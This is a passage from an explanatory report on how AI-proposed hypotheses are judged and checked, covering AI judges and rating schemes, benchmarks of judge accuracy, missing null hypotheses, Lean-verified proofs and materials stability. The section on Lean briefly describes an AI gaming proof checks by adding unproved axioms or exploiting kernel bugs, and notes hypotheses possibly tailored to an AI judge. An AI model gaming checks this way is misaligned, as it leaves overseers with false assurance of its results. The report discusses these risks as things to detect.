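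The rule against changing the method also makes the second study unlike ordinary research. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, note that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project began with, because researchers revise it as results come in. An idea that fails as first written may lead to one that works. The Stanford experiments tested only the first version, which is usually what people have to judge when deciding whether a proposal deserves a few months of someone's time.

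Newer proposals may look weaker to reviewers than the 2024 ones did. In a blind review for *IdeaTaste* (2026), proposals from recent models scored 20 points below 2026 papers on expected success, but only 4 points below on presentation. This comparison favours the papers, whose ideas had already survived testing. The blinding was also weak, since reviewers flagged 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers.

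Where experiments are cheap, a laboratory can test every idea instead of predicting which will work. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built software that turns a model's ideas into code, tests them and gives the model the results before it proposes more. On one task, training a small model to solve mathematics problems, the best idea raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course. On another, the best idea cut the time needed to train a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the best human solution took 2.1 minutes. This approach needs a result that a computer can score quickly, which rules out most of biology and medicine.

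Larger questions remain harder. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) had AI agents work for six days, with thousands of dollars of computing, on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written those papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often agents would fail.

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) tested current models on much smaller projects. Six models read recent NLP papers and proposed 415 follow-up experiments, each small enough to run in 45 minutes. Separate AI agents attempted all of them, including those the proposing model had ranked last. Three AI auditors and two AI novelty judges, rather than human experts, rated 194 of the experiments as sound, valuable and new, and 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. Kanke found no evidence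 that a model's first choice among its own proposals was better than the one it had written down first.

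## Can AI models judge hypotheses before they are tested?

Kanke's experiment gave little reason to trust a model's ranking of its own proposals. But a system that writes thousands of hypotheses needs some way to sort them, and no panel of experts could read them all. Developers therefore use an AI judge, a language model that rates or ranks hypotheses and is often the same model that wrote them.

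### Scores, tournaments and reward models

In direct scoring, the judge uses a rubric to score each hypothesis separately on qualities such as novelty and feasibility. This takes only one request per hypothesis, but judges tend to give almost all hypotheses similar scores, which makes them hard to rank.

In a tournament, the judge reads two hypotheses and picks the better one. Many systems turn the results into Elo ratings, a method from competitive chess. Before A meets B, their ratings give an expected score for A:

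E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the match, A's rating changes to

R_A + K × (S − E)

where S is 1 if A won, 0.5 for a draw and 0 if A lost. K sets the most that one match can move a rating.

*ART* (2025), which describes tournaments between answers from language models, uses K = 32 and gives the example of a match between opponents rated 1,600 and 1,400. The favourite's expected score is 0.76. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.24, or about 8 points, and the underdog loses the same number, so the ratings become 1,608 and 1,392. If it loses, it falls by about 24 points to 1,576, and the underdog rises to 1,424. Developers can change these rules, and in ART's own version S depends on the margin of victory, so a favourite loses points if its win is narrow.

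The Bradley–Terry model uses the same curve but fits all the matches at once, so their order doesn't matter. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used it to rank AI systems from more than 6,000 blind comparisons by 105 computer scientists.

Developers can also train a judge on experts' choices. They collect pairs of hypotheses for which an expert has stated a preference, and adjust a language model until the score r that it gives each hypothesis predicts those preferences:

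P(expert prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The result is a reward model, which can score a new hypothesis without a match.

### What a Co-Scientist rating measures

Google's Co-Scientist ranks its hypotheses by Elo rating. A high rating means that the AI judge tended to prefer a hypothesis to others in the same tournament. It isn't the probability that the hypothesis is true. If every hypothesis in a tournament were false, one would still come first, perhaps with a high rating. Only differences between ratings matter, since adding 500 points to every rating would leave every expected score unchanged.

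Gottweis and Natarajan (2025), in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*, acknowledge that Co-Scientist's rating "is not based on an independent ground truth", but they offer some evidence that it is informative. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with known answers, Co-Scientist's higher-rated answers were more often correct. Experts' preferences also seemed to match the ratings on a small sample of 11 research goals. Neither result shows how well the ratings identify true hypotheses when nobody knows the answer.

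The ratings also rose as Co-Scientist spent longer on a problem, eventually passing those of experts' best unaided guesses. But Co-Scientist revises its hypotheses using feedback from its own tournaments, so the rise may partly reflect hypotheses tailored to its judge rather than better ones. Yang and Shi's experiment showed how far a judge's ratings can diverge from the truth.

*CytoCoScientist* (2026), a system for biological research, also rates hypotheses in tournaments, but it treats the ratings only as a "relative preference for testing priority" within each round. It picks the top four hypotheses and only then tests their predictions on patient data.

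The choice of judge can also change which system wins. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two AI judges compared ideas from a new system, InsightAgents, with those from an older one, AI Scientist-v2. Both judges favoured InsightAgents on average across five criteria. But in one of the individual comparisons, GPT-5.6 Sol gave InsightAgents 77% of the points and Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 34%. A developer who used only one of these judges would have missed this disagreement.

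### Using a model's own probabilities

A judge doesn't have to be asked for an opinion. Researchers can instead use its next-token probabilities to measure how predictable it finds a hypothesis, much as they did in BrainBench. Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, gave models the background to a study and its research question, followed by a candidate hypothesis, and computed

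score = −(1/n) Σ ln p_t

where n is the number of tokens in the hypothesis and p_t is the probability that the model gave to token t after reading everything before it. If a three-token hypothesis had probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its score would be 1.54. Lower scores are better, because they mean that the model found the text less surprising. A second version uses the raw numbers, called logits, from which the model calculates its probabilities.

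Rajwal and colleagues tested whether models could pick out a paper's published hypothesis from among 16 candidates, using 1,323 papers in 12 disciplines. Guessing would succeed 6% of the time. Seven fairly small models ranked the published hypothesis first 33.0% of the time on average. GPT-5, which the researchers simply asked for its top five, put it first 16.6% of the time. The best result, 53.1%, came from Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, using raw logits. The researchers warn that they chose this figure afterwards as the highest of 14 combinations.

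They also report that GPT-5 placed the published hypothesis above only 37% of its rivals. This is below the 50% expected from random ordering because the scoring rule counted the published hypothesis as last whenever GPT-5 left it out of its top five. Placing it in the middle of the unranked candidates instead would raise the figure to about 57%.

The method may succeed mainly because of wording rather than science. Experts wrote the published hypotheses, which may read more smoothly than the alternatives. The smallest model did best, and all seven models agreed on the published hypothesis for only three papers when scored by raw logits. Both results are suspicious. Removing the background and the research question would help test whether wording explains the success. If the published hypothesis still came first about as often, the models would be responding to its wording.

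Memorisation is a less likely explanation, because the papers appeared in 2024 or later and the two strongest models' training data ended in December 2023. But the test measures whether a model can recognise the hypothesis that researchers pursued, and some of the alternatives may also be true. A score that rewards predictable text is likely to penalise unfamiliar ideas, which is a serious drawback in a search for new ones.

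### Can AI judges spot an unsound study?

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on soundness, meaning whether a proposed study could properly test its hypothesis, whatever the result. For example, a study that compares a new method only with weak alternatives is unsound even if the method works. Soundness should be easier to judge than truth, because many flaws are visible in the plan.

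The researchers began with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference whose reviewers score soundness separately. They kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and largely agreed. They labelled a paper sound if its average score was at least 3 and unsound if it was at most 2, and dropped those in between. A language model extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan without the results. After checks against the original papers, this left 1,099 proposals, 641 sound and 458 unsound.

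Twelve models judged the proposals under two prompts. The standard prompt asked for a structured assessment. The strict prompt told the model to call a proposal unsound unless the idea and the experiments were clearly strong. The table gives the averages and the results for five of the models. The "Share sound" columns assume a pool where only 10% of proposals were sound to begin with.

| Judge | Standard: sound passed | Standard: unsound passed | Share sound | Strict: sound passed | Strict: unsound passed | Share sound |
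|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 | 91.8% | 74.0% | 12% | 36.2% | 19.9% | 17% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 99.4% | 98.0% | 10% | 76.1% | 60.7% | 12% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 96.1% | 74.0% | 13% | 35.9% | 10.9% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.8% | 62.8% | 14% | 18.8% | 5.6% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 71.8% | 13% | 66.4% | 27.8% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.6% | 35.4% | 19% | 0.0% | 0.0% | none passed |

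Under the standard prompt, the average judge does barely better than random choice. The strict prompt raises the share of accepted proposals that are sound to 17%, but the judge then rejects 64 of every 100 sound proposals.

The prompt mostly changed how readily the models approved proposals, not how well they told sound ones from unsound ones. Its effect also varied greatly between models. GPT-5.4 was the best judge under the standard prompt but rejected everything under the strict one. So a developer would have to tune the wording for each model on proposals with known labels, and repeat this whenever the model changed.

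ScholarEval, a system that reads the literature before scoring an idea, still had trouble separating sound proposals from unsound ones when Ho and colleagues tested it. At most cut-offs, it approved nearly everything. At the strictest cut-off they report, it passed 73.3% of the sound proposals and 65.7% of the unsound ones in the subset they examined.

### Do the labels hold up?

The ICLR reviewers had read whole papers, including the results, which the models were not given. A reviewer may notice a problem with a plan only after reading the results, or may be more generous about a weak plan because the results are impressive. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be reasonable judgements of what they were given.

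To check this, 12 machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone. Under the standard prompt, the models passed 64.8% of the proposals these researchers labeled unsound and 91% of those they labeled sound. Under the strict prompt, the models passed 15% of the unsound proposals and about a third of the sound ones. Using the reviewers' labels for the same proposals, the models passed almost the same share of unsound proposals under the standard prompt (65.3%), so the tendency to approve too much is not just a result of using reviewers' scores.

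However, the published percentages imply that the two sets of labels matched for only 260 of the 327 proposals, or 80%. Of the 119 proposals labeled sound based on the reviewers' scores, the experts called 50 unsound. The experts may have been stricter, the extraction may have lost important details, or the results may have persuaded the reviewers. Only one expert judged each proposal, so the study can't show how often two experts would agree, or how well a person would do at the models' task.

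Dropping the middling papers probably made the task easier than real screening, where many proposals are borderline. The benchmark also covers only machine learning, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested.

Researchers who plant a flaw in a proposal themselves don't have to decide whose label to trust. When Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and replaced the experiments with ones that didn't match the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The model can evidently recognise a severe flaw, but the researchers found that it was insensitive to subtler ones.

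### What scientists would pursue

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI judges with experts. The team collected 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, with some in chemistry and the social sciences. A language model extracted each paper's puzzle and background but left out its hypotheses. Twenty-six models then proposed their own hypotheses, and each paper's authors received five to rate.

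In all, 6,749 scientists took part. After the researchers removed careless responses, 25,139 sets of ratings remained. In each set, a scientist rated a hypothesis's novelty, feasibility, and probability of being true, as well as their own willingness to pursue it.

Scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended most on how probable they thought it was. If a scientist rated one hypothesis a point more probable than another, their willingness to pursue it was 0.31 points higher on average, with the other ratings equal. An extra point for feasibility added 0.13, and an extra point for novelty added 0.12. Bao and colleagues conclude that scientists are averse to risk. They may be right, but a scientist who followed the expected-value rule would also favour probable ideas.

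Scientists were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, which they rated as more feasible and more probable but less novel. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue any of the hypotheses, even though they didn't rate them as worse. The difference was small. The most cited scientists in a field were 0.16 points less willing than the least cited, about half the effect of a one-point drop in rated probability. Ratings were lowest in the social sciences, though only slightly.

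All the respondents knew AI had written the hypotheses, and they didn't rate any human ones for comparison, so the survey can't show whether they would have preferred the same ideas from a colleague. Saying one would pursue an idea also takes much less effort than pursuing it.

### The missing null hypotheses

A null hypothesis predicts no effect or no relationship. Bao and colleagues counted only null hypotheses that a paper's authors seriously proposed, not the routine "no effect" assumption in a statistical test. An example would be the claim that sirolimus does not lower liver fat in patients with little STARD10, made by someone who had reason to doubt the conjecture.

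Human authors proposed a null hypothesis in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the papers where humans did propose one, no model proposed a null hypothesis. Giving the models more background or letting them search the web didn't close the gap.

One likely reason is that journals publish few negative results, so models have rarely seen them in training. Training models to please users is another possible cause, but models without that training didn't consistently propose more null hypotheses. Some authors may also have had the advantage of seeing preliminary results before settling on their hypothesis.

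A null hypothesis is informative when people expect an effect. Hardly anyone would learn from a study showing that a patient's birth month doesn't affect how well sirolimus works, but a well-chosen null hypothesis can keep many laboratories from pursuing the same mistake. It would be easy to make a model write more null hypotheses, and most would be true, but choosing informative ones requires knowing what a field takes for granted.

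Bao and colleagues also examined 39 million papers in medicine and the social sciences. The share of abstracts with a null statement had been rising, but fell after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. This fits the idea that AI is steering researchers away from null results, but the data can't establish the cause. Researchers may, for instance, have moved to larger datasets, in which true nulls are harder to find.

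A judge that scores hypotheses one at a time can't detect that a whole type is missing. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) sorted ideas into types and found a similar imbalance. Depending on the model, 47% to 64% of the ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the ideas in published papers. This is probably partly because the models were given several papers and asked to find gaps across them. Bao and colleagues measured variety by how similar the texts were, and found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, produced about as much variety as human authors. Both findings can be true, because ideas on very different subjects can still be of the same type.

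### AI judges against the scientists

Bao and colleagues gave three AI judges the same rubric as the scientists. No judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any quality, so they accounted for at most 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. Noise in the experts' ratings probably doesn't explain such low correlations, because the repeated ratings at Duke suggest that noise would limit the correlation to something closer to 0.8.

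The AI judges' main fault was giving nearly every idea a score slightly above the middle of the scale, which can't help a laboratory decide what to drop. The scientists, by contrast, often scored weak ideas harshly. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores hardly helped.

The judges also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 out of 9, compared with 6.20 for the human ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67, compared with 4.36. This looks like favouritism, but the survey doesn't establish that, because the scientists didn't rate the human hypotheses, and experts in the first Stanford study also found AI ideas more novel. Either way, a developer who uses such a judge to compare AI with human scientists will probably get a result that favours the AI.

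Comparing hypotheses in pairs worked better than scoring them separately. On 5,000 pairs that a scientist had rated differently, the AI judges picked the scientist's favourite 53–61% of the time in direct comparisons. When the judges scored each hypothesis separately and the researchers treated the higher score as the judge's choice, the same judges agreed with the scientist only 30–55% of the time, probably because tied scores counted as errors. However, the judges' answers in direct comparisons changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

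Newer AI judges did better in *Ideation Arena*, though the ideas they compared were for computer science research. The best of the 14, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, agreed with experts on which idea was better 72.6% of the time, compared with about 51% for guessing. All the judges did worse on feasibility, where the best score was 64.6%. Two experts comparing the same ideas agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time, so no judge could have come close to 100%.

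Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on the scientists' preferences, and the resulting reward model did better than their prompted judges. On new pairs of hypotheses, the biology version picked the one that the scientist had rated higher 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The figures for the social science version were 64%, 62% and 67%.

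Bao and colleagues point out that this figure exceeds the 61% agreement between reviewers of the same conference papers. The comparison is loose, because the reviewers were different people judging finished papers, whereas the reward model was predicting one scientist's preferences among short hypotheses. The result still shows that scientists' tastes are regular enough for a model to learn, and that a small model with the right training can beat a larger one that is only prompted.

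### Is agreement with experts the right target?

All these comparisons treat experts' opinions as the correct answer, but experts overrated AI ideas before anyone had carried them out, and their ratings change when they see the same idea again. A reward model that learns experts' preferences perfectly will also learn their errors, including a preference for work that resembles their own.

Low agreement with experts says surprisingly little about whether a judge is right. If a judge's ratings correlate with the experts' at a, and the experts' ratings correlate with the actual outcomes at b, then the judge's correlation with the outcomes can lie anywhere in the range

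ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose an AI judge's ratings have a correlation of 0.35 with experts' ratings, and the experts' ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with the outcomes. The judge's correlation with the outcomes could then be anything from about −0.79 to almost 1. A judge that copied the experts exactly would have the same 0.3 correlation with the outcomes as they do.

Where experimental outcomes exist, they are a better target for models that estimate how likely a hypothesis is to be true. Wen and colleagues trained a model on the results of earlier experiments, and it predicted new results better than experts did. But outcomes are scarce in medicine and much of biology. A careful search for earlier work is better evidence of novelty than anyone's impression. To test how well a judge assesses soundness, researchers can plant flaws in hypotheses and count how many the judge finds.

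Experts are hardest to replace in judging whether a question is worth answering. No experiment can settle that, and the standards change as a field learns more. For this reason, Bao and colleagues argue that closer agreement with experts should not be the final goal. A model trained on the preferences of 2026 will need retraining as those preferences change, and people will have to supply the new ones.

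A laboratory can check whether its AI judge is useful by testing some of the hypotheses the judge ranked low. Systems like *CytoCoScientist* test only the top few from each round. If half of those succeed, the judge may have chosen well, or half of the whole pool may have been likely to succeed anyway. Testing a random sample of the low-ranked hypotheses would distinguish these cases, though it would mean running some experiments that the judge predicted would fail.

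## How are AI-proposed mathematical conjectures checked?

A laboratory rarely has the resources to test the hypotheses that its AI judge ranked low. In mathematics, testing often takes so little effort that the ranking matters much less. A computer can calculate both sides of a proposed formula to thousands of digits, or search millions of cases for one that disproves the conjecture. These checks can refute a conjecture, but establishing a claim about infinitely many cases takes a proof, which a computer can now check too.

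### Agreement to many digits

Programs proposed mathematical conjectures well before language models existed. The Ramanujan Machine, which a team at the Technion in Israel announced in 2019, looks for formulas for constants such as π and e. It computes one long list of simple expressions containing the constant and another of continued fractions, which are fractions nested inside fractions. When two entries agree in their first few digits, it recomputes them to many more. *The Ramanujan Machine* (2019) marks this find as "new and unproven":

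16/(12 − π²) = 9 − 27/(23 − 160/(43 − …))

The numbers 9, 23, 43 follow the formula 3n² + 11n + 9, and 27, 160 follow n(n + 2)²(2n + 1). The left side is about 7.5103. The right side gives 7.5995 when stopped at 43, and 7.5106 after six more levels.

Agreement in the first few digits may be luck. If a search makes N comparisons to d digits, the expected number of accidental matches is roughly

N × 10^(−d)

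If N comparisons are each made to d digits, about N × 10⁻ᵈ of them will match by chance. For a billion formulas and 10 digits, this is 10⁹ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 0.1, so about one such search in ten will turn up a false match. At 50 digits, the expected number falls to 10⁻⁴¹. N has to include every comparison. A million expressions checked against a million fractions make a trillion pairs, and about 100 of those would agree to 10 digits by chance. Checking another 40 digits removes these matches with little extra computation, and filters out coincidences far better than any expert or AI judge.

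The arithmetic rules out only chance agreement, and two quantities can agree for a reason and still differ. Jonathan and Peter Borwein gave an example in 1992. Summing e^(−n²/10¹⁰) over all integers n, dividing the total by 100,000 and squaring the result gives a number that matches π for more than 42 billion digits but isn't equal to it.

The Ramanujan Machine produced new formulas as well as dozens that mathematicians already knew. Several of the new ones were easy to prove, and others were still unproved when the team published its work in *Nature* in 2021.

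### Searching for a counterexample

Graffiti, a program Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote at the University of Houston in the 1980s, proposed inequalities about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. It discarded any inequality that failed for a graph in its collection or added no information beyond its earlier ones. Mathematicians took the remaining inequalities seriously, and in 1988 Fan Chung proved one of them, that the average distance between points in a connected graph is never more than the size of the largest set of points with no lines between them.

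Another surviving conjecture was that the number of colours needed to give joined points different colours is never more than the rank of the graph's matrix, a standard quantity in linear algebra. Cyriel van Nuffelen had already conjectured this in 1976. In 1989, Noga Alon and Paul Seymour disproved it by finding a graph of 64 points that needs 32 colours but whose matrix has rank 29. There are 2²⁰¹⁶ ways to join 64 labelled points, so no program could have found the graph by trying them all.

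Some counterexamples need a proof of their own. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946. The conjecture limits how fast the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow as points are added to a plane. A single arrangement of points can't disprove a claim about growth, so the counterexample needs a proof that covers arbitrarily large arrangements.

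### Why ten quadrillion cases are not enough

The Mertens conjecture is false, although a very long search found no counterexamples. It is based on a score for each positive whole number. A number scores 0 if it is divisible by a square larger than 1, +1 if it is a product of an even number of different primes, and −1 if it is a product of an odd number of different primes. The number 1 scores +1. M(x) is the sum of the scores from 1 to x; for example, M(10) is −1. In 1897, Franz Mertens tabulated M(x) up to 10,000 and conjectured that for every x above 1, M(x) lies between −√x and √x.

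In 1985, Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved that the Mertens conjecture has exceptions, though their proof didn't locate one. A later computation checked every number up to 10¹⁶ and found none. Anyone who relied on cases alone would have become more confident in a false claim. Checking more digits of a formula gives an accidental match more chances to fail, but extra cases are a poor sample because computers can only reach relatively small numbers.

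The Riemann hypothesis, which would have followed from the Mertens conjecture, also had a great deal of numerical support. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread. It says that all of these zeros except −2, −4, −6 and so on lie on one vertical line in the plane, where the real part is ½. theHigherGeometer (2026) describes a project that spent 240,000 hours of processor time verifying this up to a height of 10⁸ above the horizontal axis. The project did not cover the zeros higher up, but a proof a week later covered all of them.

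### What Lean checks

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, nearly always with a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and Mathlib is its shared library of definitions and theorems. A small program called the kernel checks each proof and rejects it if any step doesn't follow.

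Lean won't compile a proof that relies on a theorem that doesn't exist, so it catches a kind of confabulation that is hard to find in a biology proposal. The model could get around this by adding the missing theorem as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, therefore counts added axioms among the "cheats" that readers should look for. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and ordinary proofs need only three standard ones.

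The kernel can have bugs too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a spike of them in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner hasn't seen one do so unless someone asked it to. As a safeguard, Lean's developers recommend running a proof through several checkers written by different people. Breitner built one, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof of its soundness.

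### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, who works as a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and published it on 20 November 2026. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean. Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within a day:

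| Question | What the checkers did |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? | They used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same raw proof. |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with Mathlib's statement and found them identical. |
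| Is the proof valid? | Several checkers accepted it, including two with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one. |

Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems relied only on the three standard axioms, and a second kernel found no errors. Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, then rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines, and six kernels accepted that version too.

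The Riemann hypothesis is therefore proved, although nobody can yet explain the whole proof in ordinary mathematical prose. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge as saying that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's draft guide is 265 pages long and rests on thirteen assumptions that it doesn't prove. Understanding a proof matters to mathematicians who want to use its ideas elsewhere, but they can now be certain that a proof is correct before they understand it.

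### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

No checker can determine whether a formal statement matches the idea in a mathematician's head. Buzzard gives a plausible but false formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement should cover only positive numbers.

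People would soon notice that mistake, because it makes the statement false and so impossible to prove. A misstatement that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone formalised the Riemann hypothesis so that it covered only zeros whose real part is greater than 1. The zeta function has no such zeros, so the statement would be vacuously true, and Lean would correctly accept a short proof of it.

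An early version of Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis could have been false because of a technical detail. The zeta function has no value at the point 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) report in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* that their first version of the hypothesis didn't exclude this point. If the assigned value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been "trivially false". Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* gives the value as about −0.977, so the omission did no harm. The current version excludes the point.

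The statements behind Alpöge's proof take up about twenty lines, so a person can read them in a few minutes. Other theorems need far more lines. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions for the most unusual groups. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. A proof is good evidence that the statement isn't false, but weaker evidence that it isn't easier to prove than the intended theorem.

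Sometimes the formal theorem is meant to be something other than the paper's main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code proved its main result.

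The informal statement can also be ambiguous, so two people could formalise it differently and both be right. Erdős stated some of his problems this way, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Thomas Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each for his website.

### How many open problems have fallen?

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, reports that in the few months before December 2026, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems. One might suspect that AI systems mostly find counterexamples, which suit a fast and tireless search. But Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, or 21%.

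These counts include only successes. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, some of which settle only special cases. OpenAI has also withdrawn three of the proofs. None of the three had Lean code, but more than half of the papers had none, so three papers picked at random would all lack it about one time in six.

### Theoretical physics has no such referee

Theoretical physicists also work by calculation, but they usually check an answer against another person's calculation. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. One problem is to redo a published calculation about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime for four dimensions. The researchers compared each AI agent's final number with the specialist's. The best agent,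 which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and could search the web, got 49 right.

Astra's score was lower at first because several of its answers disagreed with the specialists' solutions. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and in all these cases the corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer. A laboratory that had trusted the original solutions would have rejected correct results as confabulation.

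The corrections were made because Astra's answers differed from the specialists', so a mistake that Astra and a specialist had both made would have counted as a success. Some specialists had used AI tools for their own solutions, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, likewise found faulty grading when experts re-marked answers to other physics tests.

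A wrong argument can also produce the right number, and *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, warns that numerical agreement doesn't establish that a derivation is valid. Even a valid derivation shows only what a theory predicts, and experiments are needed to test whether nature follows the theory.

### What cheap certainty changes

In the earlier pool where 0.2% of hypotheses were true, 11% of those that passed both a filter and an experiment were true. A proof checker lets through practically no false theorems, so if it replaced the filter and the experiment, nearly everything that passed would be true, however few of the original conjectures were. The main downside of wild speculation would then be the computing time it uses. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each of OpenAI's results cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost as much, each success cost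 between about $1,100 and $11,000.

That is little to spend on a problem that has been open for decades, but it can be too much for a conjecture that nobody cares about. We also learn much less from a failed proof attempt than from a failed drug trial, since the conjecture may be true but hard to prove. And a valid proof doesn't show that a result is new, since solutions to Erdős problems have turned up in old papers.

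Ordinary papers are also becoming easier to check. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own results. More of the remaining work is in choosing problems and stating them correctly. When Chandra and colleagues asked agents for new physics problems, the agents dwelt on details that a person might find uninteresting. Left to Solve, a website that invites people to set their AI agents to work on open problems, listed 57,410 problems, of which 1,939 already had a statement in Lean.

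## How many AI-predicted materials turn out to be real and new?

Researchers can confirm that a predicted crystal exists only by making it, which means mixing the ingredients, heating them and finding out what formed. AI systems have proposed hundreds of thousands of crystals, far more than laboratories can make, so researchers first rank them by the energy above the convex hull, a computed proxy for whether a compound would hold together or break up into other compounds.

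### A worked example with two elements

The calculation starts with a compound's formation energy, the difference between its energy and that of its pure elements. Researchers usually compute it with density functional theory, an approximate method from quantum mechanics, and give it in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom. A negative value means the compound has less energy than the separate elements, but it may still be unstable because its atoms could rearrange into other compounds with even less energy.

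Suppose elements A and B form one known compound, AB, with a formation energy of −400 meV per atom. The pure elements are at 0 by definition. A model proposes A₃B, at −150. The same four atoms could instead form one unit of AB and leave two atoms of pure A, for an average of

(2 × −400 + 2 × 0) / 4 = −200 meV per atom

A₃B is 50 meV per atom above the −200 average for AB and pure A, so it should break up into them. The model also predicts AB₃, at −260 meV per atom. Its atoms could instead form AB and pure B, which also average −200, so AB₃ is 60 meV per atom below that mixture and should be stable.

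On a graph of energy against the share of B, the convex hull is the chain of straight lines that joins the stable compounds, with nothing below it. Adding AB₃ pulls the chain down and can leave other compounds above it. For example, AB₂ at −290 meV would have been stable before AB₃ was added, because a mix of AB and pure B averages −267 meV at that composition. But a mix of AB and AB₃ averages −307 meV, so AB₂ is now 17 meV above the hull. A compound on the hull is therefore stable only relative to the competitors computed so far.

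### What the hull leaves out

The calculation describes crystals at absolute zero, so it can miss compounds that form in a hot furnace and survive cooling. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025) gives silica as an example. In August 2025 the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystals, listed 21 forms of silica within 10 meV of the hull, but cristobalite, a common form, was not among them.

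The hull also leaves out disorder. In many crystals, two similar elements share the same set of positions at random. The calculation needs a definite atom in each position, so the databases contain ordered versions. Heat favours the random arrangement. If two elements share some positions equally, the random version should win above a temperature of roughly

T = ΔE / (f k ln 2)

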